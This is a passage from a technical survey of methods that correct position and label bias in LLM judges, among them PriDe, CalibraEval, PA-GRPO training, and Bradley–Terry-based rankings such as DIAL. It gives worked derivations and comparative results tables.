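| No correction | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Flat at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

The loss would be lower still, at −0.5, if the curve returned 1, 1 and 0. So the spread term not only rules out the flat curve but also pushes the corrected values toward the extremes. These values are useful for choosing a winner but shouldn't be read as the judge's confidence.

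For a curve that jumps straight from 0 to 1 at some cut-off, the loss is a count of flips. It adds 1 for each pair that flips in the ordinary swap, adds 1 for each pair whose verdict changes in the place swap, and subtracts 0.5 for each pair that is consistent in the ordinary swap. Minimising the loss then means finding the cut-off with the fewest flips.

The fitting works as follows:

1. Draw K pairs, ask the judge about each in the three prompts, and collect the 3K probabilities of A.
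2. Sort them from lowest to highest and add 0 and 1 at the ends. Call the sorted values z₀, z₁, ..., z_M.
3. Give each value z_k a parameter d_k, which starts equal to z_k. The height of the curve at z_k is the sum of exp(d) up to that value, divided by the sum over all values:

g(z_k) = (exp(d₀) + ... + exp(d_k)) / (exp(d₀) + ... + exp(d_M))

4. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, until they hardly change.
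5. Extend the curve to probabilities that did not occur in the sample.
6. For each remaining pair, ask the judge once, convert the probability of A with the curve, and choose A if the result is above 0.5.

Step 3 imposes the ordering constraint because exp(d) is always positive, so the curve can only rise. A higher observed probability of A therefore always gives a higher corrected one. Li, Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that the judge's bias toward a label doesn't depend on what the answers contain. If p0 is higher than p2, the constraint prevents the correction from making Y the consistent winner.

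The same constraint limits what the place-swap term can achieve. If p0 is 0.80 and p1 is 0.70, a curve that never falls can return the same value for both only if it is flat between them. Other pairs require it to be flat over different ranges, but it still has to rise somewhere.

Step 5 uses the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to a set of points. Wherever a point is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. The points from step 4 already rise, so there is little to average except where several sampled probabilities are identical. Here the algorithm mainly fills the gaps between the points.

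### CalibraEval on six judges

Li, Chen and colleagues tested six judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and PreferenceBench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a verified better answer, and PreferenceBench has 1,998 pairs with criteria for judging them. The prompts asked for a letter and no explanation. The table shows how well each judge's choices agree when the answers' places and labels are swapped, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged across the three benchmarks and multiplied by 100.

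| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

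Contextual calibration made every judge less consistent, as expected from the argument about empty answers. For Qwen-14B on RewardBench, kappa fell from 19.7 to −1.6, which is slightly worse than chance. Domain-context calibration helped the three weakest judges a little and hurt the other three. Telling the judges to avoid position and label bias lowered the average for five of the six.

CalibraEval has the highest average for every judge, and the highest kappa in 14 of the 18 combinations of judge and benchmark. But the gains are smaller when kappa is converted to a rate of agreement. If a judge picks X and Y about equally often, a kappa of 31.1 means that it makes the same choice for two arrangements of the same pair 66% of the time. That is the rate for Llama-3-8B without correction. PriDe raises it to 69% and CalibraEval to 70%. For GPT-4o, the rate is 89% with or without either correction.

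The next table gives the average RStd and accuracy. With two options, Li, Chen and colleagues' version of RStd is about 1.4 times as large as the one defined earlier.

| Judge | RStd: none | RStd: PriDe | RStd: CalibraEval | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: PriDe | Accuracy: CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
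| Qwen-14B | 13.6 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen-72B | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| ChatGPT | 9.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

CalibraEval roughly halves the lean of most judges but adds at most 2.5 points of accuracy. For GPT-4o it adds 0.1.

Both kinds of swap contribute to the result. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's kappa rose from 20.1 to 26.8 when the loss used only the ordinary swap, to 27.4 with only the place swap, and to 32.0 with both. CalibraEval also worked with four different prompts and with other pairs of labels, such as "Alice" and "Bob". CalibraEval and PriDe both helped less when the prompt contained worked examples, which already made the judges more consistent.

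In the main test, Li, Chen and colleagues fitted each method on the whole test set, without its human labels, and then scored it on the same pairs. For RewardBench, the curve has 8,957 parameters fitted to 2,985 pairs. Overfitting is less of a risk than it would usually be with so many parameters, because a rising curve can change a verdict only by moving the cut-off.

The number of judge calls is a more serious problem. Fitting on every pair takes three calls per pair, compared with two for both-order judging, and anyone who has made those calls could average the results instead. The paper doesn't compare CalibraEval with averaging. CalibraEval saves calls only when it is fitted on a small sample. With 10% of the pairs, it needs 1.2 calls per pair, and Li, Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT then kept more than 85% of the improvement.

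### PriDe and CalibraEval in a 2026 test

In their work on training judges, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used PriDe and CalibraEval as baselines on four benchmarks. They judged every pair in both orders and measured the consistency rate. The table shows this rate, in percent, without correction, with PriDe and with CalibraEval.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 / 46.2 / 42.1 | 56.3 / 66.7 / 62.1 | 83.4 / 86.1 / 79.1 |
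| JudgeBench | 34.8 / 16.2 / 15.7 | 45.5 / 48.8 / 56.4 | 62.1 / 63.5 / 61.0 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 / 69.1 / 44.4 | 70.2 / 72.6 / 72.8 | 85.1 / 86.7 / 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 / 52.8 / 34.4 | 73.8 / 79.1 / 71.2 | 84.3 / 88.2 / 86.7 |

PriDe helps the weakest judge most, adding 21 to 47 points on three of the benchmarks. It adds only 1 to 4 points on Qwen3-32B. CalibraEval does worse than PriDe in 9 of the 12 combinations and worse than no correction in 4.

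The exception for PriDe is Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, where consistency falls by more than half. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, because PriDe's accuracy there is 49.1%, about what one would expect from a judge that can't tell the answers apart. Under forced choice, a judge is right in both orders, wrong in both, or right in exactly one. The pairs that are right in exactly one order are the ones that flip, and each contributes half a point, so

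accuracy = consistent accuracy + (1 − consistency rate)/2

With PriDe, Llama-3.1-8B was right in both orders on 7.2% of the pairs and flipped on 83.8%. A flipped pair is right in only one of the two orders, so it counts half, and the accuracy is 7.2 + 41.9 = 49.1%. About six sevenths of that accuracy comes from flipped pairs. Choosing at random for every prompt would give about the same accuracy but would flip on only half the pairs.

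However, the fall from 34.8% may be partly an artefact. Before correction, the judge was reportedly consistent on 34.8% of the pairs but right in both orders on only 6.1%, so it would have chosen the wrong answer in both orders on 28.7%. Even random guessing should be right on about half of the consistent pairs. Perhaps Zheng, Yuan and colleagues counted pairs with no usable verdict in either order as consistent. If the judge was actually consistent on about 12%, twice the share it got right, PriDe did no harm. The reported accuracy of 35.0% also differs from the 38.7% that the identity gives. Several Qwen results don't fit the identity either, some by more than six points, so small differences in this test mean little.

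The same study reports RStd for Llama-3.1-8B. RStd reflects the difference between the two places' shares of flips, and the consistency rate reflects their sum, so together they show how the flips divide between the two places. The paper doesn't make this calculation.

| Benchmark | RStd before | RStd with PriDe | Flips in each direction before | Flips in each direction with PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
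| MT-Bench | 0.364 | 0.078 | 74% and 1% | 35% and 19% |
| JudgeBench | 0.216 | 0.107 | 54% and 11% | 53% and 31% |
| PreferenceBench | 0.386 | 0.051 | 77% and 0% | 21% and 10% |
| RewardBench | 0.331 | 0.029 | 67% and 1% | 26% and 21% |

Before the correction, nearly all the flips on the three benchmarks other than JudgeBench went the same way. PriDe removed most of the overall lean on these three, and almost all of it on RewardBench. But 47% of the RewardBench pairs still flipped, almost evenly in both directions. Only 1% had originally flipped in the rarer direction, so some of these pairs had been consistent or had flipped the other way before the threshold moved.

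### Training a judge to ignore the order

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues propose changing the judge itself with PA-GRPO, a modified version of a reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt, each output gets a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

This can fail to correct position bias when the two orders of a pair are separate prompts. If a judge always answers "A", all eight of its outputs get the same high reward in the order where A is right, and all eight get the same low reward in the other order. Each output's reward equals its group's average, so the judge learns nothing.

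PA-GRPO puts outputs from both orders in one group of 16. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with small adjustments for length and format. Each output is also matched with one from the other order, and both gain 1 if they choose the same answer or lose 1 if they don't. For the judge that always outputs "A", the eight correct outputs now get 1 − 1 = 0 and the eight wrong ones get −1 − 1 = −2. The wrong outputs are below the group average of −1, so training makes "A" less likely in the order where it is wrong.

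The training needs pairs with known winners and access to the model's weights. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues took the judging pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots, and kept only those on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent. The table gives that model's consistency rate in percent. "Reasoning" means that the model thinks step by step before giving its letter.

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct | Untrained, reasoning | GRPO | PA-GRPO, direct | PA-GRPO, reasoning |
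|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 68.2 | 80.6 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 48.5 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 61.3 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 82.7 |

The paper's main comparison is between the untrained model without reasoning and the trained model with reasoning, which exaggerates the effect of training. Reasoning alone raises MT-Bench consistency by 43 points, and it helps more than PriDe on all four benchmarks except PreferenceBench. But it requires more output per verdict and is hard to combine with PriDe, which works best when the model gives its verdict immediately.

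Ordinary GRPO accounts for much of the remaining gain. PA-GRPO's changes add 2 to 7 points over ordinary GRPO for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 to 1.8 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B trained with PA-GRPO is consistent on about 92% of pairs on three benchmarks but on only 75.2% on JudgeBench. Its accuracy on JudgeBench is 59.4%, two points lower than with ordinary GRPO. Rewarding consistency more heavily doesn't help much. Doubling the weight of the consistency reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency on MT-Bench by 0.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.1.

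The largest gain on multiple-choice questions was on GPQA. The answer Qwen3-8B chose most often across all 24 orders of the options was correct on 30.4% of questions before training and 56.7% after, compared with 43.8% after ordinary GRPO training.

Training teaches the judge to handle the swap it practises on, but this carries over only partly to other arrangements. In PA-GRPO's training, an answer always changes its place and its label together. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues changed only one of them, in the tests already mentioned for JudgeBench, the trained Llama-3.1-8B had these consistency rates:

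| Benchmark | Only labels change | Only order changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |

On PreferenceBench, changing one thing disturbs the judge far more than changing both, and it lowers accuracy from 86.2% to about 75%. The model seems to have learned to rely on "A" coming before "B", at least on these prompts. Testers who use such a judge should keep the prompt layout it was trained on.

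### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Li, Chen and colleagues find CalibraEval better than PriDe for every judge, while Zheng, Yuan and colleagues find it worse in most of their tests. The disagreement remains when the judge and the benchmark are the same. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, the two studies report these reductions in RStd:

| Study | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|
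| Li, Chen and colleagues | 22% | 62% |
| Zheng, Yuan and colleagues | 91% | 11% |

PriDe and CalibraEval both correct an ordinary verdict by moving a cut-off on the probability of A. In the 2026 test, PriDe found a cut-off that removed almost all of the position bias, but the fitted version of CalibraEval did not. This suggests that the problem was how CalibraEval's curve was fitted, rather than a limit of the method.

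The amount of data is a likely reason. Li, Chen and colleagues gave every method the full test set, whereas Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used small samples of unspecified size. A small sample should hurt CalibraEval more, because it fits a whole curve, with three parameters for every sampled pair, while PriDe with two answers estimates only one number.

The studies also test different prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues include prompts with crossed labels, which CalibraEval sees during fitting. A prior estimated from ordinary swaps doesn't apply to those prompts. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues test only the ordinary swap, which PriDe's estimate suits. Their untrained Llama-3.1-8B also had an extreme bias in one direction, which is the easiest kind to remove with a single number.

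Finally, each team proposed its own method and had less reason to tune the others. This applies more to the first study, which proposed CalibraEval, than to the second, which used both methods as baselines.

A tester who has only a few dozen swapped pairs and always uses the same layout should therefore prefer PriDe. CalibraEval is worth trying with several hundred pairs or more, especially if the labels and positions vary.

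### A third test and corrections fitted to human labels

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* compares CalibraEval with simply averaging both orders, a comparison the CalibraEval paper lacks. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, and it output its confidence as a number, so the test didn't need token probabilities. To measure position error, the study orders the two chatbots in each pair by name, then groups the pairs by whether the first-named chatbot's answer came first or second. It reports the larger of the two groups' calibration errors. The table shows this error in percent, with the datasets ordered from largest to smallest.

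| Dataset | Pairs | No correction | Both orders averaged | CalibraEval | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| PPE (user votes) | 10,200 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 13.4 |

CalibraEval reduces the error on the three large datasets and increases it slightly, within the margin of error, on the two small ones. This fits the idea that CalibraEval needs a lot of data. Averaging does about as well or better on all five datasets, but it takes two calls per new pair, while CalibraEval takes one after fitting. With a more biased judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, CalibraEval does better than averaging on the two largest datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it lowers the error from 41.0 to 7.6, compared with 10.4 for averaging.

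The last column shows the study's own method, CaLLM, which learns its correction from human preferences. It uses the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ in content, so its correction can vary from pair to pair, unlike PriDe's prior or CalibraEval's curve. CaLLM has the lowest position error on four of the five datasets and raises accuracy by 4.6 points on average.

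That gain in accuracy may not come from removing bias. A model trained on the content of the answers and thousands of human choices can learn directly which answers people prefer, even if the judge contributes little. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* also tests Platt scaling, which uses the same human labels to fit a simple curve to the judge's confidence but doesn't use the content of the answers. Platt scaling improved accuracy by only one or two points on each dataset.

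## Estimating a position effect from verdicts alone

PriDe and CalibraEval need probabilities, but many judges return only a letter. A single letter doesn't show whether the judge preferred the answer or its position, so it can't be corrected on its own. Many verdicts can still reveal a position effect if the order of the answers varies in the right way. The methods in this section use that effect to correct a ranking of systems, and most of them leave the individual verdicts unchanged.

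### Counting the two kinds of flip

If a judge has seen some pairs in both orders, its flips alone give an estimate of the position term b. Let s again be the judge's preference for answer X over Y, in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the first place are b + s when X comes first and b − s when Y does. The chance of choosing the first place both times, divided by the chance of choosing the second place both times, is then

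e^(b + s) · e^(b − s) = e^(2b)

The preference s cancels, so this ratio is the same for every pair, however good the answers are. If F pairs flip toward the first place and G toward the second, the estimate is

b ≈ ½ ln(F/G)

Case 1 of the earlier example had 24 flips toward the first place and 6 toward the second, so b is about 0.69. Case 2 had 15 of each, so b is zero.

Like the share of first-place choices, b does not show how many pairs flip.

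### Scores for systems, and a term for the order

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, uses all the verdicts and does not require the judge to see every pair in both orders. It gives each competitor a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one beats the other. A competitor that leads by 1.1 wins 75% of the time. The competitors can be single answers but are more often chatbots whose answers to many questions the judge compares. Only differences between scores matter, so the average score is usually set to zero.

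Davidson and Beaver added a term for the order in 1977:

log-odds that the first-shown competitor wins = s(first) − s(second) + b

In sports, the same term represents home advantage, and the standard R package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes it as an option. Fitting the model means finding scores and a value of b that reproduce each competitor's number of wins and the number of wins from the first position.

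The term matters most when some systems come first more often than others. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found this imbalance in MT-Bench data, where Claude-v1 mostly came second and LLaMA-13B mostly first. A judge that favours the second place therefore overrates Claude-v1, and more comparisons on the same schedule make the wrong ranking look more certain. Their estimate of b is −0.165, so the first of two equal systems wins 46% of the time. They print a 95% interval from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, since the estimate lies midway between −0.253 and −0.076. The term also varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, twice the size of the average, so each judge needs its own term.

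### Which comparisons are enough

Cai and colleagues prove exactly when the verdicts determine both the scores and the position term. The condition uses a graph with a point for each system and a line for each comparison between two systems. The lines must connect all the systems and contain a loop in which the orders do not cancel. On a walk around the loop, each comparison counts as +1 if the system just left was shown first and −1 if it was shown second. The orders cancel if the total is zero.

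The score differences around a loop always add up to zero, so the log-odds around the loop add up to b times the total count.

Suppose three systems X, Y and Z have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the judge has b = 0.5. This design works:

| First | Second | Log-odds that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Y | Z | 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Z | X | −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5 |

The loop from X to Y to Z and back to X has a count of +3. Its log-odds add up to 1.5, so b = 1.5/3 = 0.5. Subtracting b from each of the log-odds gives the true differences between the scores.

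Without the third comparison there is no loop, and the design fails. The evaluator knows only that both remaining log-odds are 1.5, which fits all of these explanations equally well:

| Position term | X's lead over Y | Y's lead over Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | X, Y, Z |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| 2.5 | −1 | −1 | Z, Y, X |

Even the ranking is open, and a million more comparisons of the same two kinds would not settle it.

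The shortest loop that lets us estimate the position effect b is one pair of systems judged in both orders. With X first, the log-odds for X are 1.5. With Y first, the log-odds for Y are −0.5. Their sum is 2b = 1, so b is 0.5. The remaining pairs then need to be judged in only one order, as long as the comparisons connect all the systems.

The two orders can come from different questions, with X first on half and Y first on the other half, because X and Y are systems, not single answers. An evaluator who randomizes the order for each question therefore meets the condition with one call per question. PriDe, by contrast, has to show the judge the same two answers twice.

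A loop of three systems always works, because three counts of +1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. Larger designs can fail even if they have many loops. Suppose a developer compares two new models, A and B, with two old ones, C and D, and always puts the new model first. The loop from A to C to B to D and back has counts of +1, −1, +1 and −1, which add up to zero, so the judge's lean toward the first place cannot be distinguished from an advantage of the new models. Swapping some of the comparisons or comparing A with B would separate the two effects.

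The estimate of b can be imprecise even when the condition is met. If the evaluator always shows systems in alphabetical order, the loop through X, Y and Z has a count of only +1, so dividing by the count does not reduce the combined error of the three log-odds. If all the log-odds are about equally uncertain, this design needs nine times as many comparisons as the first design or a swapped pair to estimate b as precisely.

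Designs without a swapped pair also depend more on the model being right. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with log-odds of 1.5 and with the winner shown first. Fitting the model would give equal strengths for the three systems and a b of 1.5. But an unbiased judge with circular preferences would give the same verdicts. Swapping the order of one pair would distinguish between these explanations.

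### Averaging the orders is not the same as removing the term

An alternative is to combine the two orders before fitting the scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which ranks systems with a jury of LLM judges, makes the probabilities from the two orders symmetric before it fits a Bradley–Terry model. As the earlier example of both-order judging showed, averaging two probabilities shrinks the preference between two answers. Averaging also shrinks small differences more than large ones, which is a further problem for a ranking.

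Take X, Y and Z with scores of 1, 0 and −1 again, but a judge with b = 3:

| | X against Y | Y against Z | X against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability for the better system when it comes first | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| When it comes second | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Log-odds of the average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Probability with b removed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

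After averaging, X leads Y by 0.20 and Y leads Z by 0.20, so X should lead Z by 0.40, but the table gives 0.54. No three scores can fit all three leads. Cai and colleagues prove that this mismatch occurs for almost any scores when b is not zero and the comparisons contain a triangle.

In practice, averaging the two orders often does little damage. Under this model it never changes which of two systems is ahead, and with b = 0.5 it would reduce a difference of 1 only to 0.94, which is close to a harmless change of scale. Removing the position term has a bigger advantage over averaging when the orders are unbalanced, because averaging needs both orders for every pair.

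### DIAL's judges and its tests with unbalanced order

Cai and colleagues built DIAL on this model, with a separate position term and separate scores for each judge. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, 18 of them open models, and showed every pair of answers in both orders. (They dropped a 22nd judge that declared a tie more than half the time.)

| Benchmark | Systems | Answer pairs | Judgments | Ties |
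|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 20 | 7,738 | 321,668 | 6.6% |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 1,199 | 49,172 | 6.7% |
| PandaLM | 5 | 945 | 39,324 | 11.1% |

The fitted position terms differ between judges in both size and direction, and they are broadly larger for judges that flip more often.

The test of unbalanced order used the five judges that flipped most on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept every judgment in one order but only 5% of the swapped ones, then measured how well the fitted scores predicted human choices that were not used in the fitting. DIAL's predictions stayed stable on all three benchmarks, while those of a model that ignored both answer order and judge identity got markedly worse.

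They then added eight artificial judges that chose the first place 90% of the time, regardless of the answers. DIAL can describe such a judge with equal scores and a b of 2.2, so its verdicts do little harm. Models without a position term count the same verdicts in favor of whichever systems tended to come first, and their predictions got even worse.

Cai and colleagues also reduced the share of swapped judgments to zero on Chatbot Arena, and DIAL remained stable. This agrees with the loop condition. Without swaps, the order follows a fixed numbering of the systems, as in the alphabetical example, but 189 of the 190 possible pairs were compared, so the comparisons form many triangles.

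Nobody knows a real judge's true position term, so these tests measure predictions of human choices instead. Simulations allow a direct check. With four simulated judges and 20,000 comparisons, in which one system in each pair came first 75% of the time, the typical error in b was 0.039. Most of the true terms were between 0.3 and 1.2 in size.

### The separate step toward human preferences

Removing the position term gives the judge's preference without the effect of order, but that preference can still differ from what people prefer. DIAL therefore has a second step, which combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus, assumes that people's scores are the consensus multiplied by a single number, and estimates that number from human verdicts.

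This saves human labels because only one number is left to estimate. Ranking ten systems from human verdicts alone requires estimating nine, and the theory predicts about nine times the error. In simulations with at most 200 human verdicts, the second step reduced the error by a factor of 8 to 14. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.75 to 0.98.

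The simulation made the assumption true by design. In another simulation, where people's preferences differed from the judges' consensus, the error stopped falling at about 0.04, however many human verdicts were available. A similar gap appears in real data from the 828 Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English. A statistical test rejected the consensus fitted to all prompts in every usable split of the data. It did not reject a consensus fitted to the non-English prompts alone. An adaptive version of DIAL gives the human verdicts more weight when the judges' consensus predicts them badly.

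### Three judges on the same summaries

*BayesJudge* also uses a position term but gives each pair of answers its own preference, so it needs no loops between systems. It does need verdicts on every pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues combine these verdicts with human ones and update the estimates as each new pair arrives. Their model allows ties, which do not distort the estimate of b because the probability of a tie cancels out of the odds of one answer beating the other.

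They tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a benchmark with human ratings. The table divides the order-dependent pairs by direction. A "mixed" pair must have a tie in one order and a winner in the other, because a judge that picks a winner in both orders picks either the same position or the same answer twice. The last two columns compare ½ ln(F/G) with the term that Zhang and colleagues fitted, doubled to match the scale used here.

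| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First place | Second place | Mixed | b from the flips | b as fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 (0.1%) | 794 (87%) | 113 (12%) | −3.3 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 (8%) | 273 (83%) | 29 (9%) | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 (27%) | 68 (48%) | 36 (25%) | −0.3 | −0.2 |

One number describes Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias almost completely, because nearly all of its flips go the same way. But correcting for the bias does not make the judge useful. When b is −4.7 and the judge picks the second summary in both orders, the evaluator learns only that the judge's preference is probably weaker than 4.7 in either direction. That is true of almost any two summaries, so the 794 pairs contain very little information about quality.

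DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the opposite case. Its position term is close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues call the judge "effectively position-invariant", yet its verdict depends on the order of the answers in 142 pairs. The term accounts for only the excess of 30 flips toward the second position, not the 38 flips in each direction that offset one another or the 36 mixed pairs. Under the statistical model, these are close calls, but they could also come from biases that differ from pair to pair.

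A very strong bias is also hard to measure. The estimate of −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 depends on the only pair that flipped toward the first position. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the estimate of b was 2.8 for a judge with a true b of 4.0, although they describe the recovery as accurate.

### What the models assume

All these methods assume that a judge has one constant position term. The term cannot be a fixed property of the judge, because it changes with the task and the prompt. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted position terms for 15 judges that compared short factual answers in both orders. Theirs are −0.84 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.08 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, similar to the values on the summaries. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, they found +0.05, which is no bias at all. Like PriDe's prior, the term therefore needs a new estimate for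 each task and prompt. (Comparisons with varied order determine the position term, but not a judge's preference for longer answers, which the next section covers.)

A large position term does not always spoil a ranking. Xu and colleagues found terms of +1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet both judges identified the five best of 30 answers without correction. When each pair is judged in both orders, the lean affects all answers equally, and the quality differences these judges detected were large enough to separate the best answers from the rest. The Opus result comes from only one set of answers, and the Sonnet result from three.

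Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose position term varied from pair to pair. When that variation had a standard deviation of 1, Kendall's tau for DIAL fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, and the typical error in a judge's average position term rose from 0.039 to 0.114. The ranking held up well, but the simulated variation was random, so much of it cancelled across pairs. If a judge's bias is systematically stronger for certain systems, that bias can end up in the fitted quality scores.

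The basic model also treats verdicts as independent. Two verdicts on the same pair of answers are not independent, because an odd phrase in one answer can affect both verdicts. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, counts each pair once because counting the two orders separately would double the apparent sample. It fits the scores using only the pairs with the same winner in both orders and reports the others separately. Cai and colleagues keep all the decisive verdicts but treat those from one judge on the same two systems as a group, which widens the margins of error. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals that assumed independence contained it less often, and the shortfall grew with the number of judgments.

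Finally, DIAL assumes that a single score describes each system. This fails when one chatbot is better than another at coding but worse at writing, because its lead then depends on the mix of questions. If its answers are also shown first mostly on coding questions, the fit can attribute part of its coding strength to the judge's position bias. Randomizing the order for each question prevents this.

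## Where a single correction cannot remove the bias

PriDe divides every verdict by one prior, CalibraEval passes every probability through one curve, and DIAL gives each judge one position term. If a judge's bias differs from pair to pair, some flips will remain no matter how well these corrections are fitted. The derivation below, which is not in any of the papers, shows which ones.

### Which flips a cut-off can remove

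Let the judge's log-odds for label A be b + s when A labels answer X and b − s when A labels answer Y. As before, s is the judge's preference for X and b is the bias, but b may now vary by pair. With a separate b and s for each pair, these formulas fit any judge.

With two answers, a prior and a rising curve both reduce to a single cut-off for choosing A. Call it t, in log-odds. X wins in both orders if

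b + s > t and b − s < t, which is the same as s > |b − t|

Y wins in both orders if s < −|b − t|. The verdict therefore depends on the order whenever

|s| ≤ |b − t|

If b is the same for every pair, setting t equal to b makes the right-hand side zero, and the judge becomes consistent on every pair where it has a preference. If b varies across pairs, no single value of t makes the right-hand side zero for all of them.

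The derivation also shows how to recognise a varying bias. In the usual layout, where A always labels the first answer, a pair flips toward the first place if b is above t and toward the second if b is below it. With a constant b, all flips go the same way, so flips in both directions mean that b varies or the verdicts are partly random.

Suppose half the pairs have b = 1 and the other half have b = −1. Their priors are 0.73 and 0.27, which average 0.50, so PriDe corrects nothing and every pair with |s| below 1 still flips. A different cut-off may not help either, as these four pairs show. The judge prefers X in all of them.

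| Pair | b | s | Log-odds of A when A is X | Log-odds of A when A is Y | Verdict with cut-off 0 | Verdict with cut-off 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Flips | X |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | X | X |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Flips | Flips |
| 4 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | X | Flips |

Moving the cut-off to 1 stops pair 1 from flipping but makes pair 4 flip, so two pairs flip with either cut-off. If all the preferences were as weak as 0.5, the move would make the judge more consistent by halving the number of flips, but less balanced, because all the remaining flips would favor the answer in second place.

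Real biases are probably spread more smoothly. If b and s are independent and normally distributed, and s averages zero, the best cut-off is the average of b. The share of pairs that still flip is then

(2/π) · arctan(spread of b / spread of s)

where the spreads are standard deviations.

| Spread of b relative to s | Pairs that still flip |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 50% |

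After PriDe removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's lean on RewardBench, 47% of the pairs still flipped. By this formula, the model's bias would vary about 0.9 times as much as its preferences do. This is a rough estimate, but PriDe users can check the spread directly, because the swapped sample gives b and s for each pair. If the values of b vary widely, their average will not be much use.

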